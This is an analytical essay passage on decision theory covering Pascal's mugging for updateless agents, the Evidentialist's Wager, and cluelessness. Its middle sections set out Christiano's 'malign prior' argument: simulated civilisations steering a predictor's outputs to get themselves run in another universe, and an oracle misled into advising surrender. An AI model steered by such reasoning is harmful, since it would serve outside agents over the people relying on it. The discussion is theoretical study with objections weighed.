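The woman can count the muggers who stay away as a benefit of her policy only because she evaluates the policy using her prior probabilities. If she updated on meeting a stranger, she would have to count the selective muggers as well. But the same calculation also includes worlds she has since ruled out, and if her utility is unbounded, those worlds can determine her decisions.

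Suppose her prior gave one chance in 10²⁰ to a world whose ruler holds 10³⁰ people captive. He will kill them unless he predicts that, in our world, she would give five dollars to the first man she meets in a blue hat. Everything she has seen since shows that she does not live in his world. If she updates, she keeps her money. Under UDT, she compares five dollars with

(1 ÷ 10²⁰) × 10³⁰ = 10 billion lives

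and looks for a man in a blue hat. More evidence against the ruler's existence would make no difference. In Demski's example, the lizards needed a prior probability of one half. When utility has no limit, almost any probability will do.

Most of the worlds an updateless agent has ruled out are harmless, because nobody in them predicts what she does here, so her choice changes nothing there. The troublesome worlds contain a predictor who cares about her behaviour and would act on it whether or not she was likely to comply. A simplicity-based prior gives some weight to many such worlds. De Blanc's 2009 theorem is a particular problem for an updateless agent because it concerns policies, and she has to rank policies.

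Updating only partly solves the problem. Yudkowsky puts a limit on how far a century of experience can shift the odds, so a ruler with enough captives could still influence an agent who updates. Updating does give her considerable protection, because no number of captives that would fit in the observable universe could influence her. But the unbounded utility function seems to contribute more to the problem than the refusal to update, since bounding it would limit the ruler's influence whether or not the agent updates.

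### A wager on evidential decision theory

Decisions made elsewhere can raise the stakes even when nobody makes a threat. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruist who is unsure which decision theory is correct should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right.

Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine in place of money. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B, and otherwise it is empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation is:

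Take box B only: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives

Take both boxes: 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives

Taking one box is therefore better by 8.8 lives under EDT, while taking both is better by one life under CDT. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in CDT and hedges by weighting the advantage in lives under each theory by her confidence in that theory. Taking one box scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and taking both scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she takes both.

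But the universe may contain many other people who reason somewhat as she does and face similar choices. Under EDT, her taking one box is evidence that they will too, so the lives they would save count in its favour. Under CDT they make no difference, because she cannot affect what they do. If her choice raises the probability that each of them takes one box by one percentage point, each adds 0.088 lives to EDT's side:

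| Correlated agents | EDT's advantage for one box | Weighted at 1% | CDT's advantage for both boxes, weighted at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 lives | 0.088 | 0.99 |
| 1,025 | 99 lives | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 million | about 88,000 lives | about 880 | 0.99 |

With more than 1,025 such agents, she should take one box even though she is almost sure this is a mistake. MacAskill and colleagues consider these numbers conservative, citing Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. If only one in a billion of those people faced a similar choice and reasoned a little like her, there would be ten million such agents.

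The argument depends on hedging, which MacAskill and colleagues support by varying the stakes. If the second box holds only a stick of gum and the opaque box may hold a million doses, most people feel that one should leave the gum. If a million lives are at stake according to CDT and only the gum according to EDT, they feel that one should take both. Someone who followed only the theory she believed would have to ignore this difference. She would also have no reason to pay $5 for a book that proved which theory was correct, even if lives depended on her choice.

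Hedging also faces an unsolved regress. Anyone unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure how to hedge between them, then how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues therefore defend only the claim that if one ought to hedge, one should generally do what EDT recommends.

The paper does not consider what hedging would do to a victim of blackmail. Take the letter about termites. Once it has arrived, EDT favours paying by $999,000 and CDT favours refusing by $1,000:

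0.001 × $999,000 = 0.999 × $1,000

A woman who thinks EDT has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right should therefore pay, even before she counts other people who might receive such a letter. A predictor could collect money from people who are 99% sure that paying does nothing for the house. MacAskill and colleagues say that their wager also supports FDT against CDT, since FDT is sensitive to what similar agents do. But FDT agrees with CDT that she should refuse to pay, so hedging can favour EDT against both. This seems a serious objection to this kind of hedging, at least for people who are confident that the letter is a trick.

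### Is the wager a mugging?

MacAskill and colleagues do not mention Pascal's mugging. They say that hedging is appropriate when the stakes differ greatly and the credences "aren't very different", which would exclude a mugger's credence of one in a quadrillion. With a credence of 1%, the comparison with mugging is weak. Philosophers who ignore tiny probabilities would not ignore one that large, and nobody can raise the stakes just by naming a larger number, because the number of correlated agents is a question of fact.

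However, the calculation sets no lower limit on credence. With ten million correlated agents, a credence of about one in 880,000 is enough. With 10¹⁶ agents, the required credence falls to about one in 880 trillion, which approaches the credence Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger's promise.

The limit disappears if the universe is infinite, as several leading theories in cosmology imply. Infinitely many people would then save lives whichever option the agent chose, so adding up the lives saved would give an infinite total either way. MacAskill and colleagues instead compare the options' expected value within larger and larger regions of space and time around her. As the region grows, the stakes stay the same under CDT but grow without limit under EDT. So for any credence in EDT above zero, taking one box is the better choice in every region above a certain size.

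That is fanaticism about decision theories, and it resembles Beckstead and Thomas's result about adding up the utilities of several moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that their method for infinite worlds conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. They recommend the infinite version only to people who want to avoid saying that many infinite worlds cannot be compared. The finite version, with a modest credence, does not depend on that method and is much more persuasive.

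### Agents inside the prior

So far, the distant agents have been part of what the decider believes. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that they might also be able to change what she believes. His argument concerns the universal prior, the simplicity-based prior of Solomonoff induction. Suppose somebody uses this prior to predict the data from a camera and bases an important decision on the prediction. Christiano reasoned roughly as follows:

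1. Some very short programs compute vast universes in which intelligent life evolves.
2. The inhabitants of such a universe may discover that its laws are simple. They can then infer that the program computing it has a high weight in the universal prior, so that what they do affects other people's predictions.
3. They look for worlds where someone relies on the prior for an important decision, and arrange for their own universe to produce the same data as that person's camera.
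4. Their program has now predicted everything correctly, so it keeps its weight. When the important decision comes, they produce whatever data will push it in the direction they want.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, by Mark Xu, gives the example of a decision about which computer program to write and run next. The inhabitants of one universe could influence that decision so that someone in another universe writes them into existence, letting them "break into" that universe.

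A program that simulates a second universe whose inhabitants imitate ours could be shorter than an honest program, even though the honest one needs only our universe. The honest program must also specify which part of our universe the data comes from, and there are vastly more dust clouds and stars than cameras. The imitators' program needs no extra instructions for this, because the imitators want to influence people who make decisions and so look for them on their own. If this made their program 20 bits shorter overall, it would start with about a million times the weight of the honest one.

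*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic of that argument. He had thought that if a good prior gives the imitators serious weight, then so should we, and that they are part of what there is to know. He later concluded that the prior is defective because it gives no special weight to the hypothesis that the predicting agent is a physical thing inside the world, as every real agent is. A program that singles out decision makers therefore gets an advantage that a more reasonable prior would also give to the honest program.

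He still doubts that the argument works in practice. The imitators' universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late moment takes many bits. Its inhabitants must care a lot about other universes, have enormous computing power and perhaps coordinate with rival imitators. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes and nothing strange happens. Wei Dai had suggested that the imitators could avoid this by abandoning each simulation after interfering and starting another from the real course of events. The former sceptic replied that a limited number of moments have descriptions short enough to be good targets, so the danger should eventually fade, though perhaps only after many years.

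A different objection is that the imitators could never work out what to do. No program can compute the universal prior, because that would mean knowing which programs eventually stop. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings in a computable universe therefore cannot simulate anyone who really uses the prior, even though they can influence it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but they could not influence that approximation, because it has to favour fast programs and a program that simulates a whole universe until life evolves is extremely slow.

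One commenter answered that influence does not require a complete simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. This is a fair reply about understanding the approximations, but it does not solve the problem of speed. Critics also doubt that the imitators could find out which part of their universe the program reads out as its prediction. Defenders reply that the imitators could try many parts at once and would need to succeed only occasionally.

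### Weighing the simulators by what is at stake

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* does without most of this machinery. In it, humanity is deciding whether to fight a neighbouring alien civilization or surrender to its demands, and asks an honest artificial oracle which choice the president is more likely to approve of ten years later. The oracle reasons that simulations of such decisions may be far more common than real ones, so it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that most simulators have values closer to the aliens' and will show it an approving president if it advises surrender. It therefore advises surrender, although in the real world humanity would have won.

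The post's main remedy is to ask about expected value instead of probability. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real case, that each simulated decision affects 1,000 people, and that the real one affects a trillion:

Simulated: 1 million × 1,000 = 1 billion

Real: 1 × 1 trillion = 1 trillion

The real case then counts for 1,000 times as much as all the simulations together, and humanity should choose as if it were real.

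This works against simulators who control little, but it lets a one-in-a-million possibility outweigh everything else because its stakes are larger. A simulator could exploit that by promising an enormous reward outside the simulation. The post concedes that such rewards are possible but argues that decisions in the simulator's own, larger universe would matter even more. That argument also relies on the largest stakes, so it doesn't protect against a mugger who can always name larger ones.

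One commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposed refusal instead, since simulators have no reason to simulate an agent who would never do what they want. Another replied that she would not recognise their influence as a threat. To her it would just be a belief about what will happen next, and she needs some beliefs to choose at all. Even if she could recognise it, refusing would work only on simulators who cared about her policy and not on indiscriminate ones, as is also the case with muggers.

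### When the direction of the effect is unknown

The oracle claimed to know what most simulators want. People know much less about agents they cannot reach, and may not know whether influencing those agents would do good or harm. Philosophers call this kind of ignorance about the effects of one's acts "cluelessness."

Some agents whose decisions are correlated with the altruist's may have opposite aims. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who makes the same choices as the altruist but gives his winnings, half the size of hers, to a charity that undoes the work of her own. One such twin halves EDT's stakes, from $9,600 to $4,800. With enough of them, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, because her taking one box would be evidence that they were all taking one. Other agents might tend to do the opposite of what she does. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be a striking coincidence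 if the effects in each direction balanced exactly, so EDT's stakes will be very large in one direction or the other.

But the agent has to know which direction. Suppose there are a million correlated agents, and she thinks it equally likely that they all share her aims or that they all oppose them. EDT's advantage from them is then

½ × 88,000 − ½ × 88,000 = 0 lives

She is sure that the effect is enormous, but she has no evidence about its sign, so she decides based only on her own patients and takes both boxes. If she thought it 50.1% likely that the others shared her aims, the two sides would differ by 176 lives. Even weighted at 1%, that difference would be enough to make her take one box.

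She has some reason to lean that way. She knows of one agent who reasons as she does and has her values, namely herself, and people who reason alike may tend to want similar things. But the universe may also contain a great many artificial or alien minds whose aims have nothing to do with how they reason. It is hard to see how anyone could tell 50% from 50.1% on evidence like this.

In everyday cases, the remote effects of acting and not acting need only roughly cancel. Helping someone across the street might cause a hurricane years later, but not helping might cause one too. A difference of a trillionth of a trillionth between those probabilities would hardly matter, because hurricanes do limited damage. But with a million correlated agents, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to decide the choice.

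She could respond that she has no exact probability, only a range from 40% to 60%. Under EDT, the other agents then contribute between −17,600 and +17,600 lives to the advantage of taking one box. Weighted at 1%, this is between −176 and +176, while everything else favours taking both boxes by less than one life. Some probabilities in her range favour one box and others favour both, so the stakes don't cancel. The range describes her ignorance more honestly than an exact 50%, but it leaves her choice undetermined, even in cases where it had seemed easy.

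Bob is in a similar position if he has no idea whether extorters who punish refusal outnumber the rivals who punish payment. If he leaves the probabilities vague, he has no clear reason to pay or to refuse. He could then refuse because he does know that paying costs him $1,000. That seems sensible, but it requires a principle that expected utility theory does not supply, namely that one may set aside effects whose direction one cannot judge.
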